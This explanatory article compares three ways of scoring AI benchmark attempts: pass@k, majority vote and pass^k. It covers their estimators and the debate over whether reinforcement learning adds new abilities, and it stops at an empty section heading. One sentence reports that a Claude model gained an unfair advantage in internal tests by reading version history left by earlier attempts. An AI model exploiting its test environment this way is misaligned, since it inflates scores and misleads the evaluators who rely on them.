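# One success in k tries, a majority vote, or success every time: three standards for whether an AI can do a task

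## Attempts, success rates and the three counting rules

Researchers test what an AI model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks whose results can be marked right or wrong. The models are mostly large language models, programs that produce text, including computer code and commands to other software, one small piece at a time. If such a model tries the same task ten times, it may succeed six times and fail four, so whether it "can do" the task depends on how researchers count the results.

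Three counting rules are in common use. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. A majority vote counts it as solved if the most common answer among the k attempts is correct. Pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k" or "pass to the k") counts it as solved only if all k attempts succeed. The same attempts can score high under pass@k and very low under pass^k.

### Why the same model succeeds and then fails

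At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Software then samples the next token, which means drawing it at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the sampling. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, and higher temperatures give less probable tokens a larger share of the draws. Two programs generated from the same prompt may then differ only in a variable's name or, as *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out, use entirely different algorithms.

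Answers still vary at temperature 0, although that setting should remove the variation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the reason to rounding. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. The company sampled 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0 from one open model, Qwen3-235B, and got 80 different texts. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. This part of the variation therefore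 comes from the way providers run models, and they can remove it, though doing so makes the models run more slowly.

Agents add another source of variation. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and reacting to results that can differ between attempts. In the company Sierra's customer-service benchmark, *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) ran the agent at temperature 0 but had a second language model play the customer at temperature 1, so the customer's wording changed from one conversation to the next. The machine an agent runs on can also affect its success rate. The AI developer Anthropic ran one of its models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six different limits on memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the success rate was 6 percentage points higher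 with no limit than with the strictest one. Some of the gain came from fewer crashes, and the rest came from approaches that only work with plenty of memory, such as installing a large software library before starting.

This makes published scores quite noisy. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested twelve combinations of model, temperature and scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) on 500 software-repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-Bench-Verified. They ran each combination ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 runs. Depending on the combination, the score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across the ten runs, and temperature 0 did not narrow the spread. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and small differences then grew into different strategies.

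### One task, k attempts

An *attempt* is one complete, fresh try at a task, with the system and conditions kept the same across attempts. The *per-task success rate*, written p, is the probability that an attempt at a particular task succeeds. It depends on both the system and the task, so another system may have a quite different p on the same task. A benchmark's *pass@1* is the average of p over its tasks.

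Success rates can vary widely between problems in the same benchmark. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, includes three short programming problems on which one attempt succeeded with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

Suppose now that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds in every other case. All k succeed with probability p multiplied by itself k times. For a single task, then:

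- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

At k = 1 both equal p, but they diverge quickly as k grows. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts. The chance that three attempts all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%. Of the three problems above, the hardest for Codex, with p = 0.005, has a pass@100 of about 39%.

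For any p strictly between 0 and 1, pass@k approaches 1 and pass^k approaches 0 as k grows. With enough attempts, almost any task the model has some chance of completing counts as solved under pass@k, while almost any task it doesn't complete perfectly counts as unsolved under pass^k, so neither rule means much unless k is fixed.

The majority vote has no formula of this kind, because the correct answer wins if it turns up more often than any single wrong answer, and that depends on how the wrong answers are spread as well as on p. For example, with p = 0.4 and nine attempts, if every failure gives the same wrong answer, that answer has probability 0.6 and the correct one wins only about 27% of the time. If no two failures agree, the correct answer needs to appear just twice, and it wins about 93% of the time. The exception is a question with only two possible answers, where all failures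 agree and p is enough to determine the success rate. Voting also requires answers that can be compared. Numbers and multiple-choice letters are easy to compare, but two computer programs may do the same job without sharing a line, so a vote over programs first needs a test of whether two of them agree.

The rules have separate origins:

- Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), in *SPoC*, a study of turning pseudocode into programs, scored their system by its "success rate at B", the share of tasks it solved within a budget of B trials; Chen and colleagues took the idea over, credited them with it, and made pass@k a standard measure for code.
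- Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the majority vote over sampled answers, on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning agree with each other more than incorrect ones do.
- Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k in the τ-bench paper, for work such as customer service where the same request must get the right treatment every time.

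"Attempt" meant different things in the first two papers on pass@k. Kulal and colleagues counted each call to the compiler as a trial, and their best method used the error messages from failed trials to guide its search. Chen and colleagues sampled each program independently from the same model, as the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k requires.

### Three tasks, eight attempts

A benchmark of three tasks illustrates how the rules work across a set of tasks. The system's success rates on the three tasks are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and it makes eight attempts at each.

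| Task | p (one attempt) | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 100% | 43% |
| Middling | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Hard | 10% | 57% | 0% |
| Average | 50% | 86% | 14% |

The figures are rounded; the middling task has a pass@8 of 99.6% and a pass^8 of 0.4%. The same system on the same tasks scores 50%, about 86% or about 14%, depending on the counting rule. Nearly all of the gain from pass@8 comes from the middling and hard tasks, and nearly all of the pass^8 score comes from the easy one.

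A majority vote over eight attempts would succeed about 45% of the time on average if all the wrong answers to each task were the same, and about 72% if they were all different, counting ties as failures. The three success rates cannot narrow that range further.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the general rule of computing the metric for each task first, then averaging over tasks. Putting the average of 50% straight into the formulas would instead give a pass@8 of 99.6% and a pass^8 of 0.4%, both badly wrong for this benchmark. A published pass@1 is therefore not enough to calculate pass@k or pass^k, since the same 50% could also come from three tasks that each have a 50% success rate.

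### Estimating the scores from recorded attempts

In practice nobody knows p. Evaluators have a record of n attempts at a task, of which c succeeded, and want to estimate pass@k or pass^k for some k no larger than n. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways of choosing k things out of n. The standard estimators for one task are:

- for pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- for pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

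Both formulas use every possible group of k attempts in the record. The fraction in the first line is the share of groups containing only failures, and the fraction in the second is the share containing only successes. For example, ten attempts with two successes give 252 groups of five, of which 56 contain no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. If there are too few failures (or successes) to fill a group, the fraction is zero.

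These estimators are unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the whole evaluation they average out to the true value. Any k independent attempts all succeed with probability p^k, so the average over all groups of k attempts also has expected value p^k, even though the groups overlap. The same argument applied to failures shows that the pass@k estimator is unbiased. Making exactly k attempts and checking whether any succeeded would also be unbiased but noisier, so Chen and colleagues recorded 200 attempts per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

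The "plug-in" estimate, which puts the observed rate c/n into the formulas in place of p, is biased. Suppose p is 0.5 and an evaluator makes two attempts to estimate pass^2, whose true value is 0.25. A quarter of the time both attempts fail, and the estimate is 0. Half the time one succeeds, and the estimate is 0.5², or 0.25. A quarter of the time both succeed, and the estimate is 1. On average the estimate is 0.375, which is 50% too high. For pass@2, the plug-in estimate averages 0.625, while the true value is 0.75.

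The errors always run in these directions. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) shows that p^k curves upwards, so an observed rate that is too high raises the estimate by more than an equally large error on the low side reduces it. The curve for pass@k bends the other way. The shortcut therefore makes a system look more reliable than it is under pass^k and less capable than it is under pass@k. Chen and colleagues found that the pass@k error had not fully disappeared even with more than five times as many attempts as k. The error shrinks as n grows, so a team that records more attempts will report a higher pass@k for the same model.

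The unbiased estimators require at least k recorded attempts at every task. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a paper on a different family of language models, calculates the worst-case sampling error and gives two to four times k as a sufficient number of attempts. A record with no successes gives a pass@k estimate of zero for every k, but p may still be above zero. A task with p = 0.005 will produce such a record quite often.

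Extra attempts also can't replace extra tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points on the average success rate. Accounting for having only 20 tasks, drawn from a wider population, raised it to 7.3 points.

Evaluators can also lose independence between attempts without noticing. Jiang and colleagues criticise benchmark code that sets n to the number of unit tests (small automatic checks of a program) run on a single submission and c to the number that pass. A program that passes 4 of its 10 tests then gets a "pass@5" of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets a perfect 1, even though each program was a single attempt that failed. Subtler cases arise when attempts share an environment. Anthropic reports that in some internal tests its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version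 history left by earlier attempts. A shared shortage of memory has the opposite effect, making attempts fail together. In either case the k attempts are not independent, so the formulas do not apply to them.

### What a score has to state

A figure such as "86%" is ambiguous unless it is reported with k and the counting rule, as the three-task benchmark shows. The temperature should be reported too. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one mid-sized model was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps pass@100 because only one attempt needs to work. A team that tunes temperature for one rule may lower its model's score under another.

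Temperature can also change the single-attempt success rate, and the size of the change varies by model. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0 with the same scaffold. A larger model, Devstral-2, scored 63.5% at its recommended temperature of 0.2 and 63.8% at 0, a difference within the noise.

The last item is compute, the amount of processing behind the score. Eight attempts use roughly eight times as much compute as one, so comparing one model's pass@8 with another's pass@1 also compares different amounts of compute. Agents can use a substantial amount, and the 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000 per attempt. The resources allowed within each attempt, such as time and memory, also matter, and Anthropic argues that evaluators should document them as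 carefully as they document temperature. Bjarnason and colleagues complain that many papers report pass@1 from a single run per task and rarely state even the number of runs.

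## The case for counting one success in k

Under pass@k, a model can do a task if at least one of its k attempts succeeds. A model that writes one correct program in a hundred attempts can write that program, despite the ninety-nine failures. Similarly, high jumpers get three attempts at each height and need to clear the bar only once.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the standard reasons for this view. An average score describes the usual attempt, so it may underrate a model that fails a hard problem a few times but would solve it with more tries. They treat a problem as within the model's potential if any of k attempts succeeds. They don't measure potential by majority vote, because a vote can discard a correct answer that the model produced. They say they are not measuring practical usefulness.

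Failures count for less on this view because a model can fail for reasons that have little to do with ability, such as a confusing prompt or too little room to work in. Yue and colleagues gave their base models (models that have had only the first, general stage of training) no worked examples. The models often replied with unformatted or senseless text, yet they still solved complex problems when given enough attempts. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) found that token limits matter too. A model that reaches its limit before answering scores zero, however good its working was. Yang picked out problems on which further training had raised models' scores under a limit of about 4,000 tokens. Without that training, the models scored 44% on these problems under the tight limit and 80% with 64,000 tokens, more than the trained versions' 68%.

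Repeated attempts only help when failures vary from one attempt to the next. If a prompt misleads the model every time, all k attempts fail, and pass@k is no better than pass@1 as a guide to whether the model can do the task.

An average success rate can also hide how many problems a system is able to solve. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, point out that a rise in pass@1 from 30% to 60% could mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it has become more consistent on problems it already solved occasionally. Suppose one system always solves three problems out of ten and never solves the other seven, while another solves each of the ten 30% of the time. Both have a pass@1 of 30%. If each gets 20 attempts per problem and one success is enough, the first still scores 30% and the second scores almost 100%.

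This standard needs a limit on k, because with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. Yue and colleagues concede this, but answer that the models they tested succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is few enough for researchers to run.

### Where one success is enough

This standard was first used for code. In 2021, Chen and colleagues tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with unit tests. The model solved about 29% of them with one attempt and about 70% with 100. A programmer with a good set of tests can run all 100 programs and keep one that passes, so the 70% figure is close to what the programmer actually gets. This depends on the tests, because they determine which program is kept.

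Discoveries are similar, because researchers need to find a proof or a working molecule only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. At p = 0.005 that is 200 attempts, or about $400 at $2 each. The same success rate would be far too low for a customer-service agent. Some claims about AI in mathematics rest on the reasoning that one success is enough.

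Pass@k has a different justification for harmful abilities, where a single-attempt score would understate what a persistent user could obtain. If a model writes a working cyberattack in 1% of tries, an attacker who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. Developers have used pass@k for some tests of harmful abilities in their system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. For example, a developer may count a hacking exercise as solved if any of a dozen or so attempts succeeds.

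A model with a pass@k of zero could still do harm if an attacker makes more than k attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a rule of thumb: after n attempts with no success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 128 attempts that is 2.3%. At that rate, another 100 attempts would include at least one success about 90% of the time. Testers therefore need a k that matches the number of attempts an attacker could make, which may be far more than the testers can run.

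The argument for pass@k is weaker when a failed attempt can hurt the attacker or when the attacker can't recognise a success. A failed intrusion may alert the defenders, and someone who receives a hundred different sets of instructions for something dangerous may have no safe way to find the set that works.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers have also used pass@k to study what training does. After the first stage of training, which produces the base model, developers often apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training then makes attempts like the right ones more likely. This usually raises pass@1, often by a lot. Yue and colleagues investigated whether the trained model solves problems that the base model cannot, or only solves the same problems more often.

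For mathematics, they compared five base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning: Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The six benchmarks ranged from the school word problems of GSM8K to AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. The largest k was 128 for GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva, and 1,024 for AIME24 and AMC23. On the Olympiad benchmark, it was 128 for the Qwen models and 1,024 for Llama. They also tested two pairs of coding models, on LiveCodeBench and other sets, and one pair that solves mathematical problems with images. The starting models for the coding and image tests had already had some fine-tuning.

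At k = 1 the trained models were ahead, in some cases by nearly 30 points on AIME24. As k grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. Coding and visual problems showed the same pattern. In one 7-billion-parameter pair, the base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME24 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Hand checks of some of the reasoning suggested that lucky guesses did not explain the base models' successes.

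A model can improve on average and still lose coverage if training makes it better at easier problems and worse at harder ones. Suppose a base model solves one problem with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.02, and training changes these to 0.9 and 0.001. Pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but pass@128 falls from 96% to 56% because the model now rarely solves the second problem even in 128 tries. Yue and colleagues saw this kind of shift on Minerva, where training increased both the number of problems with success rates near 1 and the number with a rate of 0.

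They concluded that the training had sharpened existing abilities and added no new ones. They measured how probable the base model made the trained model's solutions, and found that the base model was already likely to produce them. That check covered only two problems, with 16 solutions each. A better reason to trust the pass@k comparison is that it can detect new abilities. A model trained on a stronger model's written solutions (a process called distillation) had a pass@k well above the base model's at every k.

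The evidence that training adds little is firmer than the evidence that it takes something away. Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on problems from a competition set called Omni-MATH, and followed its scores as training went on:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
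| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Coverage on the Omni-MATH test problems fell by about 5 points over 450 steps. On MATH500 it rose by a point, then fell just below its starting level. All six training algorithms compared finished slightly above the base model on MATH500 at k = 256, and three did so on the Omni-MATH test. These figures are better described as no gain at large k than as a general loss.

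### Replies from longer training

One reply is that the training was too short. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu, Diao and colleagues, reported that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the set of problems a model can solve. Yang later tested 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including a successor model, ProRL v2. All 20 had started from models that already wrote out long reasoning before answering, a case the 2025 study had left open.

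Yang split each gain in pass@1 into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right more often once finished, and "reach". To calculate reach, Yang took the trained model's score on problems that the starting model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, then subtracted the starting model's score on problems that the trained model finished and got wrong in all eight. The subtraction matters because a model can easily fail eight times on a problem it sometimes solves.

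Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. At ProRL v2's training limit of 8,000 tokens, its whole gain on physics came from finishing within that limit. Across the models, the number of training steps barely correlated with a stricter version of reach (0.13). Many of the apparent new abilities also disappeared when the starting model got more attempts. Yang checked 121 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, and the starting model solved 87 of them with 56 more tries.

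The result for ProRL v2 depends partly on how we treat unfinished attempts. Its reach rises to 6.7 points if we include problems that its starting model never solved but on which some attempts ran out of tokens. Yang excludes these problems because the starting model might have solved them with more tokens. But a user limited to 8,000 tokens still gets answers from ProRL v2 that the starting model would not have delivered.

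### Agents that use tools

Zhai and colleagues argue that mathematics is the wrong place to look for new abilities. An agent that can search for information, read the result and search again can use strategies that repeated sampling cannot replace. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it must first find the director's name and then use that name in a second search, so a thousand attempts with one search each would not help.

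They therefore define PASS@(k,T), which is pass@k with each attempt limited to T rounds of interaction. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 questions with a search tool, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. They then made 64 attempts at each of 100 test questions in three categories, allowing up to five rounds of search where the tool was available. The number of questions solved at least once was:

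| Category | Before training | After training | Solved only after | Solved only before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

The curves for the last category crossed in the opposite direction from those in the 2025 study. At k = 1 the untrained agent was slightly ahead, 36.3% to 33.5%. The trained agent overtook it near k = 4 and had its largest lead at k = 64. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning widens the range of problems tool-using agents can solve, although it does not do so for mathematics without tools.

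This evidence is thin for so general a claim. In the last category, only six questions had different outcomes, five in one direction and one in the other, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. A model that fails a question 64 times might also still be able to solve it. The comparison with a different training method is more convincing. When the same model was trained to imitate expert searches on the same 200 questions, it solved only 73 of the 100 dependent-search questions. The reinforcement-trained agent solved nine that the imitation-trained model missed, and missed one that the imitation-trained model solved.

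Zhai and colleagues' explanation also narrows the disagreement between the two sides. They find that training made the agent more likely to use those of its existing strategies that more often led to a correct answer. This can help the agent sometimes solve a question it almost never solved before, but it cannot create a strategy whose probability was zero.

*KARL* (2026), a study of search agents, reports a larger effect. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the model's best of two attempts scored higher than the starting model's best of sixteen. But the comparison stops at sixteen attempts, and the base models in the mathematics experiments often needed tens or hundreds to catch up with the trained models.

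### Cases where coverage clearly grew

Two other experiments from 2026 used much larger values of k. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write program specifications, which are precise statements of what a piece of code must do. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 96.3% of about 300 problems within 256 attempts, while its starting model solved 85.7%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, while the reverse was true of only one problem. Chance cannot plausibly explain this difference. The gap in solve rates narrowed from 13.0 percentage points at k = 128 to 10.6 at k = 256, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve.

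*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) uses artificial problems that a model could solve within its budget only by finding shortcuts. It sorts 80 held-out problems into five levels of difficulty. On the two hardest levels, the starting model had no success even at k = 1,024, while the trained model solved such problems reliably with 16 attempts. It is very hard to describe a starting success rate far below one in a thousand as an existing ability that needed sharpening, at least for any k that a user could practically run.

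So ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes widens coverage and sometimes doesn't, partly because of how the training works. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe a common method in which the software compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the comparison gives no direction for improvement, so the model learns least from the problems that would most extend its abilities.

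Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this directly by training models to produce a particular film quotation. When they rewarded only the complete quotation, a model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned it after a slow start, while a smaller model that began at about 0.5% never did. When they gave partial credit for getting closer, reinforcement learning could teach behaviour that the model had almost never shown. The limit came from the all-or-nothing reward, and other forms of reinforcement learning don't necessarily have it.

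Cai and colleagues addressed the problem another way. In each of three rounds, they used pass@k to find problems at or just beyond the edge of what a model could solve, showed the model a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Of 538 cases in which a starting model had failed all 256 tries, 226 became solvable. The teacher supplied some of the missing reasoning, so the gain did not come from reinforcement learning alone.

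The average of −0.5 for ordinary training also combines large gains and large losses. Pass@256 for Qwen3-8B rose from 12.2% to 36.7% on AIME 2025, while for a Llama model it fell from 73.6% to 55.4% on MATH500. A study of only one of these models could have concluded that training raises pass@256 or that it lowers it, depending on the model chosen.

### How large k makes a "new" ability

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation that both sides could accept. If a problem needs five steps and a model gets each step right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If training raises the rate for each step to 70%, that probability rises to about 17%. The model hasn't learned any new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that had looked impossible if it gets a few attempts.

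The experiment used invented algebraic systems, so the models could not have seen the problems before. They were trained only on single operations, while the test problems combined two to five operations. Before training, a model failed some of the test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, it solved 22.6% of those problems at least 12.5% of the time, and its average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%.

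Wang and colleagues call these new capabilities because they define a problem as beyond a model if heavy sampling produces no solution. But in their five-step example, the untrained model would have a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. At k = 1,024, the same training would probably count as sharpening. Much of the disagreement about "new" abilities is about how rare a success can be and still count, which under pass@k is decided by whoever sets k.

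### What pass@k implies about further training

Yue and colleagues treat the base model's pass@256 as an upper bound on what reinforcement learning could achieve at pass@1, and they score each training algorithm by how far it falls short of that bound. Every algorithm they tried fell short by more than 40 points. Milletarì and Kundu disagree with this use of the metric, writing that pass@k describes repeated attempts by the current model and "neither predicts nor bounds the performance achievable after training".

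Their own experiment fits the sharpening account. They compared a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on 507 business tasks in five areas. Pass@1 rose by 3.9 to 14.5 points, depending on the area. At k = 5 the difference in coverage was no longer statistically significant, and at k = 20 it had almost vanished. They dispute what can be concluded from such a result, because another training run changes the success rates from which pass@k is calculated.

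*AuXSpec* reports a model that exceeded its supposed ceiling after reinforcement learning. The model solved 85.7% of the problems with 256 attempts before the training and 88.2% with eight attempts afterwards. Likewise, a low pass@k on a test for dangerous abilities is evidence about the current model under the conditions of the test, so a developer who trains the model further has to run the test again.

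## The case for counting the majority answer

A pass@100 score is useful only to someone who can tell which of the hundred attempts succeeded. Programmers can run tests to find out, but a student who asks a model to solve a physics problem usually can't check the answer. Majority-vote scoring counts only the most common answer, which is the one the system would give that student.

Bay and Yearick argue in *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) that a deployed system has to return a single answer, and that sound checkers exist in only a few domains, such as formal proofs and code with good tests. In other domains, they argue, pass@k measures what a model could achieve with a checker that will not be available.

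Voting also reduces the effect of both good and bad luck. If a model gets the right answer only once in fifty tries, the question counts as solved under pass@50 but almost certainly not under a vote. If it slips in only three of the fifty, the question counts as failed under pass^50, but the result of the vote doesn't change. On this view, a model can do a task if it tends towards the right answer once random variation has averaged out.

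### Self-consistency, step by step

Wang, Wei and colleagues called their voting method self-consistency. It has three steps:

1. Show the model a few worked examples, so that it writes out its reasoning before it answers.
2. Sample many solutions to the same question at a temperature above 0, so that the reasoning varies.
3. Take the final answer from each solution, ignore the reasoning, and return the answer that occurs most often.

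One test question asks how far apart a cyclist's two stops are on a 60-mile trip if the first comes after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Google's model PaLM-540B, taking the most probable token at each step, subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and then subtracted 20. Majority voting relies on this kind of agreement between sound arguments.

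Taking the majority answer from 40 samples per question raised PaLM-540B's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Three other models also improved, though the smallest rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. The baseline was a single answer at temperature 0, so these gains are not exactly the difference between pass@1 and a vote at the same temperature. Voting also made up for errors in the worked examples. When the researchers put wrong numbers into them, the score of LaMDA-137B, another Google model, fell from 17.1% to 14.9% without voting, but with voting it was 23.4%.

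Majority voting needs no extra training and no second model to judge the answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues also tried giving more weight to solutions to which PaLM assigned a higher probability, but the score hardly changed (74.1%, against 74.4% for a plain count). PaLM assigned about the same probability to its right and wrong solutions, so the probabilities were less useful than counting answers for choosing between them.

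The researchers also found that accuracy was higher on questions where more of the samples agreed. A user can therefore treat a split vote as a warning that the answer may be wrong, and a single attempt provides no such warning.

### What more votes do

Suppose a model makes 64 independent attempts at each of two questions. On the first, each attempt has a 30% chance of giving the right answer and a 7% chance of giving each of ten wrong answers. On the second, each attempt has a 40% chance of giving the right answer and a 60% chance of giving one particular wrong answer. The chance that the right answer wins the vote is the total probability of all the ways the 64 votes could be split in which it gets the most. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives this calculation for any number of answers.

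| | Scattered errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, per attempt | 30% | 40% |
| Most common wrong answer, per attempt | 7% | 60% |
| Pass@64 | 100% | 100% |
| Majority vote of 64 | over 99% | about 5% |
| Pass^64 | 0% | 0% |

With scattered errors, the right answer gets about 19 votes on average and each wrong answer gets between four and five. With one shared error, the right answer gets about 26 votes and the wrong one about 38. The model is right more often on the second question, but the majority vote there is almost always wrong, so a higher per-task success rate does not guarantee a better result under voting. Agreement is also misleading here, because the wrong answer wins the second question with about 60% of the votes, while the right answer wins the first with only about 30%.

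On the question with scattered errors, the right answer almost never gets more than half of the votes, so an evaluator who required an outright majority would give the AI a score close to zero on that question.

As k grows, the majority vote converges on the answer the model is most likely to give. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that the chance of the right answer getting more votes than a given wrong one goes to 1 if the right answer is more probable, to 0 if it is less probable, and to one half if the two are equally probable. Unless answers tie for most probable, the vote on each task therefore becomes either almost always right or almost always wrong. The benchmark score approaches the share of tasks on which the model's most likely answer is correct, so it levels off while pass@k can keep rising.

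In 1785, Condorcet proved a theorem about juries that decide between two possible answers by majority vote. If the jurors decide independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. If each is right less than half the time, adding jurors makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

The vote settles faster when the most likely answer has a larger lead over the runner-up. If that lead is γ and there are m possible answers, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that the vote returns the most likely answer with probability at least 1 − (m − 1)e^(−kγ²/2). Because γ is squared, halving the lead requires about four times as many tries for the same guarantee. The true probability can be much higher than this bound. For the question with scattered errors (γ = 0.23, m = 11), the bound is below zero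 at k = 64, though the vote is right more than 99% of the time.

### Why more votes can lower a score

Voting improves results on some questions and worsens them on others, so a benchmark score can rise or fall as k grows. Chen, Davis and colleagues tested this in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (2024), using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on four sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, which had 500 claims to check against evidence, the score rose and then fell as they increased the number of votes from 2 to 1,000.

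A question is easy in this sense if the model's most likely answer is right, and hard if some wrong answer is more likely than the right one. On one easy claim, GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict 67% of the time, so adding votes made the majority verdict almost certain to be right. On one hard claim, it gave the right verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so adding votes made the majority verdict almost certain to be wrong.

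The total can rise first and fall later because the two kinds of question can change at different speeds. For example, a benchmark of two-answer questions might have 60% easy questions, with a success rate of 0.85, and 40% hard ones, with a success rate of 0.4. Chen, Davis and colleagues used this pair of success rates in one of their simulations.

| Votes | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole benchmark |
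|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 40% | 67% |
| 5 | 97% | 32% | 71% |
| 9 | 99% | 27% | 70% |
| 64 | 100% | 5% | 62% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 60% |

Accuracy on the easy questions rises 12 points with the first four extra votes and then has almost no room to improve. The hard questions are closer to an even split, so accuracy on them falls slowly and keeps falling after the easy ones stop improving. The overall score peaks at five votes and ends below the score for a single attempt. With success rates of 0.65 and 0.1, the score can instead dip first and then climb, because the easy questions are now the ones closer to an even split.

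Single-attempt accuracy therefore does little to predict how voting will affect the score, even on questions with only two possible answers. Liu's *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) constructs five sets of questions on which one attempt is right 75% of the time. As the number of votes grows, the score stays flat on one set, falls on another, climbs slowly on a third and changes direction on the other two. Liu also shows that with two possible answers and a coin toss for ties, an even number of votes is only as good as the odd number below it, so two votes do no better than one, and 64 do no better than 63.

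This is a problem for anyone who uses the vote to measure ability. A larger k has a known effect on pass@k and pass^k, but with a vote, an evaluator who chooses k afterwards can pick the one that gives the highest score. Chen, Davis and colleagues offer a method for predicting the best number of votes from a small sample of questions. Using it makes sense for someone building a product, but a published score needs a k fixed in advance.

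### The first reasoning models

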